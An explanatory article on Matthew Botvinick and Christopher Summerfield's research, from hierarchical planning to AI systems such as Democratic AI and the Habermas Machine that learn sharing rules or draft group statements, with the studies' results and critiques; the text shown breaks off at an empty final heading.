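# Matthew Botvinick and Christopher Summerfield's joint work on AI for collective human decisions

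## From planning in one mind to decisions by a group

Matthew Botvinick and Christopher Summerfield are cognitive neuroscientists, who study how brains produce thought and choice. Both worked at Google DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, and from 2022 they were senior authors on several studies in which their teams trained AI to serve groups of people who want different things. They trained the first system to find a rule for sharing money that would win people's votes. Later systems used language models to write short statements that people with opposing opinions could accept. The best known is the Habermas Machine of 2024, an AI mediator that redrafts its statement after the group has criticised it. Before this work, both men had spent years studying how a single person plans.

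### Two careers

According to the Simons Foundation's profile *Matthew Botvinick, M.D., Ph.D.*, Botvinick finished his first degree at Stanford in 1989, medical school at Cornell in 1994 and a doctorate in psychology and cognitive neuroscience at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. He taught at the University of Pennsylvania until 2007 and then at Princeton, where he was professor of psychology and neuroscience until he joined DeepMind in 2016. He became senior director of research there and also held an honorary chair at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit of University College London.

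Summerfield trained in psychology and neuroscience at University College London, Columbia University and the École normale supérieure in Paris, according to Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield*. He is professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, where his laboratory combines computer simulation, behavioural tests and brain imaging. His college calls him a founding researcher at DeepMind in *Can AI systems think?* but doesn't give the year he started. He had joined by 2017, when a paper listed him under both DeepMind and Oxford. He was still a research scientist at DeepMind in January 2023, when he gave an interview to the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 159 Chris Summerfield*, 2023). A year later he became research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute (Wadham College, *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

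### Planning when there are too many futures

Planning is hard because possibilities multiply. If a traveller can go four ways at every station, there are four possible futures one step ahead and 4⁶, or 4,096, six steps ahead. Computers have played chess and Go at expert level by searching trees of possible moves, but in many natural settings the tree grows too fast for anyone to search. Both men worked on the same remedy, hierarchical planning, in which the planner groups small steps into larger units and thinks in those units. For example, someone going from Marble Arch to King's Cross on the London Underground plans to take the Central line to Oxford Circus and change to the Victoria line, without listing every stop.

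Botvinick approached this through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions which actions score well. In the simplest case the learner keeps an estimate V of the reward an action brings. When a reward r arrives, it moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α sets how fast the learner adjusts, and r − V is the prediction error, the amount by which the outcome was better or worse than expected. Neuroscientists took up the theory after finding that dopamine release in the brain follows a similar error signal.

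A learner of this kind has habits but no foresight. Botvinick and Weinstein (2014), in *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control*, were interested in learners that also carry an internal model of the world. The model predicts what each action will lead to and how much reward each situation holds, and the learner plans by running it forward and comparing imagined courses of action. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds ready-made subroutines, which the field calls options. An option such as "log in to email" has four parts:

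- the situations in which it can start
- a policy for what to do at each point along the way
- a condition for stopping
- a reward of its own for reaching its subgoal

The planner can then choose an option as if it were a single action.

The planner saves the most work when it can also predict how an option will end without imagining the steps in between. Botvinick and Weinstein give the example of buying cinema tickets online, where the planner predicts a 95% chance of getting them, a 3% chance that the show has sold out and a 2% chance that the website hangs, and estimates how long buying them will take and how pleasant it will be.

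Botvinick and Weinstein showed the effect in a simulation of a building whose rooms connect by doorways. Three simulated planners looked for the shortest way to a goal. The first could think only in single steps. The second also had routines for reaching each doorway, and it settled on a good route much sooner. The third could imagine jumping straight to a doorway, which saved still more planning. The researchers then gave every planner a one-in-ten chance of losing its place at each step of planning. At that rate, a chain of 20 imagined steps survives about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and a chain of four about 66%. Under this condition, jumping ahead could determine whether planning worked at all. Because human working memory is small, Botvinick and Weinstein thought people might depend on it, but the simulation cannot show whether they do. The researchers also supplied the doorway routines,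 and they treat how a learner finds useful routines as a separate problem.

Summerfield's group tested a related idea in people. For *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network* (2016), Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues recruited 22 volunteers, including Balaguer, and excluded two who navigated badly. The volunteers learned an invented subway map with four coloured lines. Two days later they travelled the network from memory in a brain scanner, pressing buttons to move north, south, east or west. The screen named the current station and the destination but did not show which line the traveller was on. Each person made about 89 journeys, averaging 5.5 moves, and on 78% of journeys every move brought them closer to the destination.

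The analysis assumed that a longer plan is harder to hold in mind. The difficulty should then grow with the number of stations left if people store a plan as a list of stations, or with the number of line changes left if they store it as a list of lines. Response times supported the list of lines, because people answered more slowly the more line changes lay ahead (p = 0.003), while the number of stations, entered in the same regression, had no reliable effect (p = 0.22). People also answered more slowly when routes doubled back, so they seem to have kept some of the map's geometry in mind as well.

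The team used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. In the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, activity rose with the number of line changes left but not with the number of stations. The pattern of activity there also depended on which line a person was travelling on, which the person could only have known from memory. The premotor cortex, further back, responded to both measures. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, activity rose as the number of stations left fell, regardless of line.

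The study had a small sample of twenty people, and their training encouraged them to think in lines, because each change of line during training required an extra key press and a one-second wait. The study is therefore good evidence that people use a hierarchy they have learned, but weak evidence about whether they would build one unprompted. Balaguer and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures could not distinguish making a plan from keeping track of one.

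Botvinick and Summerfield studied planning in parallel, and Botvinick did not co-author the subway study, but both drew on the theory of hierarchical reinforcement learning. Balaguer and colleagues relate their prefrontal result to this theory, and one reading of it is that this region represents the value of an option.

### The first joint paper and the people who carried over

In 2017, Botvinick and Summerfield published a review with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and a co-author of the subway study, and the neuroscientist Dharshan Kumaran. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), they described how brain science and AI had influenced each other and argued that a better understanding of biological brains could play a vital part in building intelligent machines. They regretted that researchers in the two fields now talked to each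 other less than they once had. In *AI and Neuroscience* (2017), a companion post for general readers, Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick added that people usually credit AI's recent progress to new statistical methods and faster computers and overlook the contribution of neuroscience.

Both men continued to make versions of this case. Botvinick reversed it in his keynote at the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), presenting deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning using large neural networks) as a source of new hypotheses about the brain. In the Brain Inspired interview, Summerfield disagreed with machine-learning researchers who say that their field has never learned anything from the brain. All of this concerns how one mind works, natural or artificial, and does not address groups of people with conflicting wishes.

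They do come into the next joint project, and some of its researchers came from the planning work. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained the vote-winning system in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. The paper's equal lead authors were Raphael Koster and Jan Balaguer, who was also first author of the subway study. Ari Weinstein, who had written the 2014 paper with Botvinick at Princeton, was also an author. Summerfield and Botvinick supervised the project and, according to the paper's contribution statement, also contributed to the ideas, analysis and writing.

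Other researchers led the studies that followed. Michiel Bakker, whom Koster and colleagues thank for comments on a draft, led the 2022 work on a language model that writes statements for people who disagree. Michael Henry Tessler led the work on the Habermas Machine. OxTalks, Oxford's listing of talks, lists him and Summerfield as joint speakers at a June 2025 seminar on it.

The overlap in researchers does not show that the planning research led to the work on groups. Reinforcement learning carried over, but its role changed. The planning papers treated it as a theory of how a mind might work, while the 2022 study used it as an engineering method to train a system to learn a rule that would govern a group of people.

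### Rules for groups

Economists call such a rule a mechanism. It turns what people do or report into a shared outcome, as a tax schedule, a voting system or an auction does. Mechanisms are hard to design because the designer does not know what people want, and people who do know may gain by misreporting it. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review that Botvinick and Summerfield co-wrote, explains this with a sealed-bid auction.

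Suppose a painting is worth £100 to one buyer and the only rival bids £80. If the winner pays their own bid, bidding £100 gains the buyer nothing, so it makes sense to bid less. If the price is fixed in advance and the highest bid only decides who gets the painting, it makes sense to exaggerate. But if the winner pays the second-highest bid, the buyer can bid £100, win and pay £80. Bidding less would not lower the price and might lose the painting. Bidding more could only matter if a rival had bid above £100, and then the buyer would pay more than the painting is worth to them. Under this rule it is best to bid honestly, at least for bidders who reason this carefully.

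Few problems have such neat answers. Economists have only partly solved the auction of two items to two bidders, and the calculation grows exponentially as bidders' preferences are described in finer detail. Reinforcement learning can avoid the algebra. A neural network generates a rule, real or simulated people respond to it, and the network adjusts the rule to increase its reward.

Someone still has to decide what the reward should be. In one well-known project, the AI Economist, researchers had a system set taxes for simulated citizens who gathered wood and stone and built houses. The researchers themselves chose the goal of maximizing total income multiplied by a measure of equality. The system set marginal tax rates above 50% at every income level, and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt that voters would accept these rates. They suggest that the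 simulated citizens are part of the problem, because real people rely on rules of thumb and feel losses more keenly than gains.

### Whose preferences?

An obvious alternative is to base the goal on people's own preferences. AI researchers call the general aim of building systems that behave as people would want "value alignment". The idea is reasonably clear for one user with settled wishes, but not for a group, because, as Koster and colleagues put it, society holds a plurality of views, and the phrase "human preferences" doesn't specify whose should count.

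The problem remains even when everyone's wishes are known exactly. Suppose three people, Ann, Ben and Cat, rate three policies from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cat | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

Policy A wins a majority vote against either rival, since Ann and Ben both like it best. Policy B has the highest total score. Policy C's lowest score is higher than that of A or B. A system trained on perfect data about these three people could recommend any of the three policies, depending on how its designers told it to combine the scores. A formula for combining individual scores into a group score is called a social welfare function, and each one has a weakness. Majority voting ignores that Cat finds policy A intolerable. Adding up scores assumes that Cat's 10 and Ann's 7 are on the same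 scale, which nobody can check directly, and it gives Cat a reason to exaggerate. Maximizing the lowest score lets one unhappy person outweigh any number of contented ones.

Before they reach the formula, designers must also decide which people to ask, and whether to trust what people say or what they do, since the two can differ. They must decide whether to take opinions as they are or let people talk first. Tacchetti and colleagues regard the lack of deliberation as a gap in any system that learns from votes or ratings alone, because democracies also rely on people exchanging reasons before they decide.

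In their 2022 study, Koster and colleagues used majority vote as the objective, rewarding the AI system for designing a policy that most players would vote for. They did not want to build values into the system in advance, partly because AI researchers may be biased or unlike the wider public. Relying on votes meant that they did not have to define a fair division of money. They still had to decide how to count the votes and who would vote, and they recruited the voters through crowdsourcing websites. They accept that majority rule can disadvantage minorities.

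## Democratic AI: learning a rule that a majority votes for

In Democratic AI, "what the group wants" means the rule that gets the most votes from people who have tried it. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) applied this definition to the old political question of how people should share wealth they create together.

### The investment game

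Four strangers play an online game for real money. At the start of each round, every player receives some coins, called an endowment. One player always gets 10, and the other three all get the same amount, which can be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The software assigns these positions at random, and they stay fixed for the whole session. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common pot and keeps the rest. The pot grows by 60%, and a "referee", the sharing rule under test, divides it among the players.

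In the voting experiments, a session began with ten practice rounds in which everyone got an equal share of the pot. The group then played ten rounds under referee A and ten under referee B, and each player voted for one of them. The software picked the referee for four more rounds at random, with each referee's chance equal to its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. Players did not know who or what the referees were, and had to work out each rule from the payouts they saw.

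The researchers compared the AI's rule with three rules drawn from political philosophy:

- Strict egalitarian: everyone gets an equal share of the pot.
- Libertarian: each player gets back 1.6 times what they put in.
- Liberal egalitarian: each player's share depends on the fraction of their endowment they put in, so giving 2 coins out of 2 counts for twice as much as giving 5 out of 10.

Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2, and the players contribute 5, 2, 1 and 0. The pot of 8 coins grows to 12.8. The fractions of their endowments that the players contributed are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2, so the liberal egalitarian rule gives the second player half of the pot.

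| Player | Endowment | Contribution | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under strict egalitarian sharing, a contributed coin becomes 1.6 coins, but the person who gave it gets back only 0.4, so a selfish player gives nothing. Under libertarian sharing, everyone profits by contributing everything, but the gap between rich and poor remains. Under liberal egalitarian sharing, if all four players contribute everything, each gets 6.4 coins. That is more than triple what the three poorer players started with, but player 1 would have done better to keep the 10 coins.

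Experiment 1, with 756 people, showed that real players respond to these incentives. Over ten rounds, contributions fell under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players soon learned to contribute, but the richest player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the other three players were poorer. To win votes, a rule therefore has to give the poorer majority a good return without discouraging the richest player, who can contribute the most.

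### How the system learned its rule

Training a neural network takes millions of games, far too many to play with people, so the researchers first built simulated players. They trained a network on records of 4,809 ten-round games from pilot studies to predict how many coins a person would contribute next, based on the game so far. They checked its predictions against the play of 384 new people.

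The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the pilot studies, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much the referee had paid them relative to their endowment. If *a* and *b* are a player's total payouts under rules A and B, each divided by the player's endowment, the chance of a vote for A was:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(a − b)))

If someone with 2 coins a round receives two more coins over ten rounds under A than under B, their chance of voting for A rises from 50% to about 80%. Someone with 10 coins a round would need ten more coins for the same effect.

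A second network then learned the sharing rule by reinforcement learning. In each round it received the four players' endowments and contributions and set each player's share of the pot. Its reward was the expected number of votes from simulated players who had also played under a rival rule. To find a strong rival, the researchers ran a tournament among a range of rules that blend the three in the table, and the liberal egalitarian rule beat all the others. The network went through 10,000 updates, each using 512 simulated games under its own rule and 512 under the rival.

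Finally, the researchers froze the network and tested its rule on new people. They could use data from these tests to update the simulated players, and they repeated this cycle before choosing a final version.

The reward depended on how many votes a rule won, so a rule that won all four votes in a group scored higher than one that won three, even though both had a majority. Democratic AI therefore treats the fourth player a little better than pure majority rule would.

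### What people voted for

The AI's rule won more votes than every rival:

| Rival | Experiment | Votes or players | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 2 | 776 votes | 66% |
| Libertarian | 2 | 740 votes | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2 | 1,744 votes | 55% |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 3 | 736 votes | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 4 | 244 players | 62% |

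Koster and colleagues report a sample of 2,508 people for Experiment 2, but the votes add up to 3,260. The lower figure seems to exclude the people who compared the AI's rule with the strict egalitarian one.

The AI's rule narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule overall, but its share of the vote differed greatly between groups. When all four players had 10 coins, it got 65% of the vote. In the two most unequal conditions combined it got 47%, and the researchers concluded that the two rules were equally good there. In their preprint, Koster and colleagues report 162 votes for the AI's rule and 210 for the liberal egalitarian one when endowments were 10, 2, 2 and 2. The published test was one-tailed, so it could detect a win for the AI's rule but not a loss. In the most unequal groups, the most popular rule was therefore probably the liberal egalitarian one, which already existed in philosophy.

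Experiment 3 tested whether training on human data had improved the AI's rule. The researchers trained another rule on simulated players who learned to maximize their own earnings. In unequal groups, this rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, the richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. When endowments were equal, the two AI rules did about equally well, so the human data seem to have mattered mainly under inequality.

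For Experiment 4, the researchers trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 per vote. Each referee shared out the pot in a group with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The human referees responded less to what people contributed than the AI did, and they gave too little to poorer players who had put in most of what they had. They practised on only three full games and a short refresher, while the AI trained on about five million simulated games, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well an experienced human could do.

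The winning rule was mostly liberal egalitarian, since it paid people according to the fraction of their endowment they contributed. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their endowment. In the worked round, players 1 and 3 are right at that threshold and player 4 is well below it. The researchers had given the network no memory, so its payouts depended only on the current round, which made it possible to describe the rule this simply.

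After voting, players answered questions about the two referees. Which referee they thought would be better for them personally was by far the strongest predictor of their vote, although their views on fairness and cooperation also predicted it. The votes therefore reflected mostly self-interest, with some concern for the group.

### When the majority votes to take everything

A rule designed to win votes may give the majority more by leaving a minority with nothing. If the earlier pot of 12.8 coins were divided among only the three players who started with 2, each would get about 4.3 coins, compared with 3.2 under equal shares. Player 1, who supplied five of the eight coins, would get nothing. In a single round, this rule would beat equal sharing by three votes to one.

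The rule fails over ten rounds because player 1 can stop contributing. The pot then shrinks to 4.8 coins, and the other three players get 1.6 each. The rival rule in Experiment 3 failed in roughly the same way. The objective protects the rich player only because the others need that player's contributions and because a fourth vote has some value.

A poor minority has no such power. Suppose three players have 10 coins, one has 2, and all contribute everything. Equal sharing and liberal egalitarian sharing both give each player 12.8 coins. A rule that pays the poor player nothing gives the other three about 17.1 each, or 16 each once the poor player stops contributing. If those three are self-interested, they would vote for it over either alternative. Koster and colleagues did not test the final rule on such a group, since in every test group three players had the same endowment and the fourth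 had at least as much.

The researchers call this the "tyranny of the majority". They argue that the danger is smaller when the question is how to share wealth, because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in real income distributions. In a DeepMind post with the same title as the paper, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had made sure the minority was the better-endowed player, and that trading off majority and minority preferences needs more work. Their argument applies only to rich minorities, and not to groups that may be both small and poor, such as a religious minority or disabled people.

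They also suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws protect them in a democracy. This could work, but someone would have to decide which groups to protect and how many votes to give up for them. Democratic AI was supposed to spare researchers that kind of value judgement. As a last safeguard, they say that human policymakers should decide whether to adopt any rule the system finds, which is sensible but relies on the policymakers to protect the minority.

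Other critics object to the name. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) call the method experimental economics combined with machine learning. They argue that democracy also needs political leadership, organized groups and public debate, and that calling a vote-maximizing algorithm democratic weakens the word's meaning. Their point about debate also applies to the method, because discussion can change what people want. Players in the investment game could learn from experience which rule they liked, but they could not argue about it. In later work with language models, Botvinick and Summerfield's team moved from votes on rules to written statements.

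### From one game to a general method

In their 2025 review, *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti and colleagues treat the investment game as one case of a broader approach. A network can be trained to maximise votes, but also a seller's revenue, total income or cooperation. A system called RegretNet learns who should win an auction and what they should pay. It finds the best design where economists already know it, and earns sellers more than earlier methods in some cases where the best design is unknown. In another study, a network handed out rewards and penalties in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The network began by rewarding cooperation and switched to punishing betrayal once cooperation had spread and rewards had become expensive.

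The review also describes several obstacles. People adapt to a new rule while the network is still learning it, so the network can end up with a rule that suited their old behaviour. One remedy is to let simulated players adapt fully to each version of the rule before the network changes it again. Simulated players may not reproduce sudden shifts in a group, such as when a new technology takes off because enough people already use it. Participants who know that their behaviour will train the system might act strategically to influence the rule, and the method has no guaranteed defence against this.

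Another problem is that designing a good rule requires knowing how people would behave under it, but nobody can observe that until the rule exists. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tried to get around this in *HCMD-zero* by starting from a random rule. Groups played two games under the same rule and voted for the game they preferred. The games differed only in how people happened to play, but the votes still carried information about which outcomes people liked. The researchers trained a better rule on these votes, gave it to new groups and repeated the process seven times, with 1,656 people in all.

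The final rule resembled the one from the first study, although the system trained on about a quarter as many human games and without a human-designed rival. The final rule won 54% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06). Botvinick and Summerfield also co-authored this study. The team notes that the method is suitable only where it is safe to try unfinished rules on people, which would exclude most tax or welfare policy. The 2025 review likewise says that AI-designed rules are not ready for real-world use.

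### Sharing a resource that can run out

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which, unlike in the investment game, a bad round could reduce what players received in the next one. Botvinick and Summerfield were again the last two authors. Four players drew on a shared pool of 200 units. In each round, a rule allocated units to the players, who decided how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200 units, and if it reached zero, the game ended.

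This time the researchers trained the AI to maximize the players' total earnings instead of their votes. In the first experiment, 160 groups of four played for up to 40 rounds. When the rule gave everyone equal amounts, the pool usually collapsed, and only 5% of games reached the end with all four players still active. When it gave people amounts in proportion to what they last returned, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing was shut out for good. Under the AI's rule, 65% of games lasted, more than half of them with everyone still active. Players earned about 150% more than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal. When people returned nothing, the AI's rule typically cut them off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full.

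The researchers used this last pattern to write a simple rule of their own. It mixes equal and proportional sharing, and the weight on equal sharing is (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool. A full pool is shared equally, but at 180 units the weight is only about 10%, so sharing is almost entirely proportional. In the second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI's rule, with less inequality between them. The researchers then retrained the AI on the new data. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per rule, players earned more under the retrained AI's rule than under the simple rule, but with more inequality.

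Players still found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. The AI, trained to maximize earnings, had therefore produced a different rule from the one people would choose. But players may have preferred the simple rule partly because their instructions clearly explained how it worked, while describing only the goal of the AI's rule.

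## Language models that write statements a group can endorse

Many group decisions end in a text, such as a resolution or a contract, and people who disagree have to find the wording first. Botvinick and Summerfield's team used language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word, for this task. The team defined "what the group wants" in two new ways. In the 2022 consensus model, it is the text with the highest predicted approval across the group. In the 2024 Habermas Machine, it is a text that members have voted for, criticised and then judged again after revision.

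### The 2022 consensus model

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They assembled 2,922 questions about British public life, such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" People in groups of four or five each wrote an opinion, and the model drafted statements meant to win the whole group's agreement. Each person then rated the drafts for agreement and quality on seven-point scales.

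The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla by continuing its training on the drafts that people had rated highly for quality. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage so that the model would keep producing a range of positions. They used those ratings to train a reward model, which takes in the question, one person's opinion and one draft, and outputs a score predicting how much that person will approve of the draft. They trained it on 10,434 pairs of drafts to predict which draft in each pair the person had rated higher.

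To produce a group statement, the fine-tuned model writes 16 drafts and the reward model scores each draft for every member. A social welfare function combines the scores, and the draft with the highest group score wins. Unlike Democratic AI, the system uses no reinforcement learning, because the researchers select among drafts instead of training the writer to earn a reward. The function comes from a standard family in economics:

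W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W = (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n), for α = 1

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted approval scores of the n members, and α sets how much extra weight the less satisfied members get. At α = 0 the formula is a plain average, which economists call utilitarian. As α grows towards infinity, only the lowest score counts, a rule they associate with the philosopher John Rawls.

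Suppose three members would rate statement A 7, 7 and 1, and statement B 5, 4 and 4.

| Statement | Ratings | Average (α = 0) | α = 1 | Lowest (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 1 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1 |
| B | 5, 4, 4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4 |

Statement A has the higher average score, but B has the higher score for the worst-off member. The preferred statement changes at an α of about 0.55, a number with no obvious moral meaning. For simplicity, Bakker and colleagues treated different people's scores as comparable.

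They used the plain average in their main tests. Participants preferred the consensus model's statements in over 70% of comparisons with prompted models, which had instructions or a few examples but no fine-tuning. The advantage over a fine-tuned model that wrote a single draft, with no selection, was smaller but still reliable. When group members began on opposite sides of a question, the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with about 41% of the time. Participants also preferred their favourite model statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time, but this is a weak comparison with human writing because members hadn't written those opinions to win agreement.

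A model could score well by writing pleasant generalities that suit anyone. To check for this, the researchers left one or two members' opinions out of some drafts without telling them. The excluded members agreed with those drafts less than the included members did, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, while both rated quality about the same. The model therefore drew on the particular opinions it was given. The gap is modest, though, and some of the statements' appeal probably had little to do with who was in the group.

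The choice of welfare function made no detectable difference. Bakker and colleagues compared statements selected at α = 0, 1 and infinity, and none of the three did best by its own measure. The plain average beat the Rawlsian rule at raising the lowest rating. The researchers suspect that the averaging version already served the least satisfied member well. It is also possible that 16 drafts from the same model rarely include two as different as A and B, so changing the formula would make little difference.

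### How the Habermas Machine revises a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. For each question, the procedure takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
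2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.
4. The machine repeats steps 2 and 3 to produce several winners. Members rate and rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's first choice.
5. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement.
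6. The machine drafts and selects again, this time using the critiques as well, and members rank the revised statements.
7. Each member says whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method. It compares candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats every other one wins. It also settles cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Identical candidates do not split the vote, which is useful because a language model often writes several nearly identical statements.

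The main changes from the 2022 system are the critiques, the members' own votes and the use of rankings instead of welfare scores. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Botvinick and Summerfield co-wrote, explains that rankings avoid comparing different people's scores and give people less to gain by exaggerating. The reward model also shrank from 70 billion parameters to 1.4 billion.

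Rankings solve one problem, but they again let a majority override a member's strong objection. In the three-member example, A now beats B by two votes to one, and the third member's rating of 1 counts no more than a 3 would. The critique stage gives that member a second chance to influence the statement. But suppose the machine revises A into a version that the three would rate 6, 6 and 4. The average and the lowest rating both go up, yet the first two members still prefer the original and could outvote the third in the final choice.

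Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object to the Schulze method for this reason. They propose that a minority should be able to block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. For example, a third of the group would have to prefer more than two-thirds of the alternatives. This wouldn't help the third member when B is the only alternative, but with 16 equally weighted candidates, that member could block A by preferring at least 11 of the others. They tested several voting rules on simulated preferences and found that the Schulze method could choose statements that did badly by this standard.

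### Against human mediators

The 2024 study involved 5,734 people in the UK, most of whom the researchers recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. To compare the machine with people, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to be the mediator. The others saw one statement from this person and one from the machine. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and also endorsed it more strongly.

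The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings, but the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings showed no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

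The human mediators were ordinary participants who received some training and were promised a bonus for each statement the group preferred. They could not question anyone or revise their text after criticism. A 56–44 result against such mediators is weak evidence of how the machine would do against an experienced mediator. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine needed seconds and the people needed several minutes.

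Some of the preference might also come from beliefs about machines. The researchers told participants that an algorithm wrote the group statements. According to MINT Lab's *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a 2025 letter to *Science* that people may have trusted the system because it seemed objective. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, suggests testing whether people judge identical statements differently when they think a machine wrote them. This experiment would be cheap and would settle much of the objection.

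It is also unclear what endorsement measures. Participants were asked "do you personally agree with this statement?", but Tessler and colleagues accept that someone may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without sharing the whole view. Sætra adds that the study did not measure whether members came to trust or respect each other more. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that in surveys after the sessions, participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure, but these answers concern the process, not the other participants.

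People might also endorse a statement because it is vague enough to mean different things to different readers. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this with the Habermas Machine's data. They counted a statement as ambiguous if readers disagreed about which concrete cases it allowed. In groups that began divided, the more ambiguous statements drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Vagueness therefore seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents. However, a language model simulated the readers in this analysis. In a separate test on university speech rules, ambiguity scores from simulated readers correlated only moderately (0.48) with those from real people.

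### Whether people changed their minds

Participants rated their position on the questions they discussed before and after each session. The researchers scored each group's agreement by subtracting the minority's percentage from the majority's, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants, the score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

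Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their agreement did not change, so reading other views was not enough on its own. In an exploratory analysis of the rounds that human mediators won, views converged to a similar degree, so the machine may not have been essential, and working from a shared draft may matter more than who or what wrote it.

The critiques improved the statements. Across the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which 245 people all wrote critiques. The machine generated some of the new statements using the critiques and others without them, and people ranked the statements based on critiques higher.

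The study cannot show whether any change of view lasted. Participants gave their second rating at the end of a session of about an hour, when the group statement was still fresh in their minds. They reported no change of view in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group in 30%, but self-reports can overstate or understate real change. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, a 2026 study of a different system, people reported small shifts in their views, but measurements before and after showed no change in the policies they supported.

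Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the results held beyond a crowdsourcing platform. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises citizens' assemblies, recruited a sample of 200 people that matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. Endorsement was about as high as before, and agreement within groups rose again.

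Every group discussed the same questions, so the researchers could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move. The researchers found no reliable link between the lean of the machine's statements for a group and the direction in which its members moved (p = 0.15). However, a sample of this size could miss a modest effect, so a lean in the statements remains a possible explanation for the shifts.

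### How much weight the minority got

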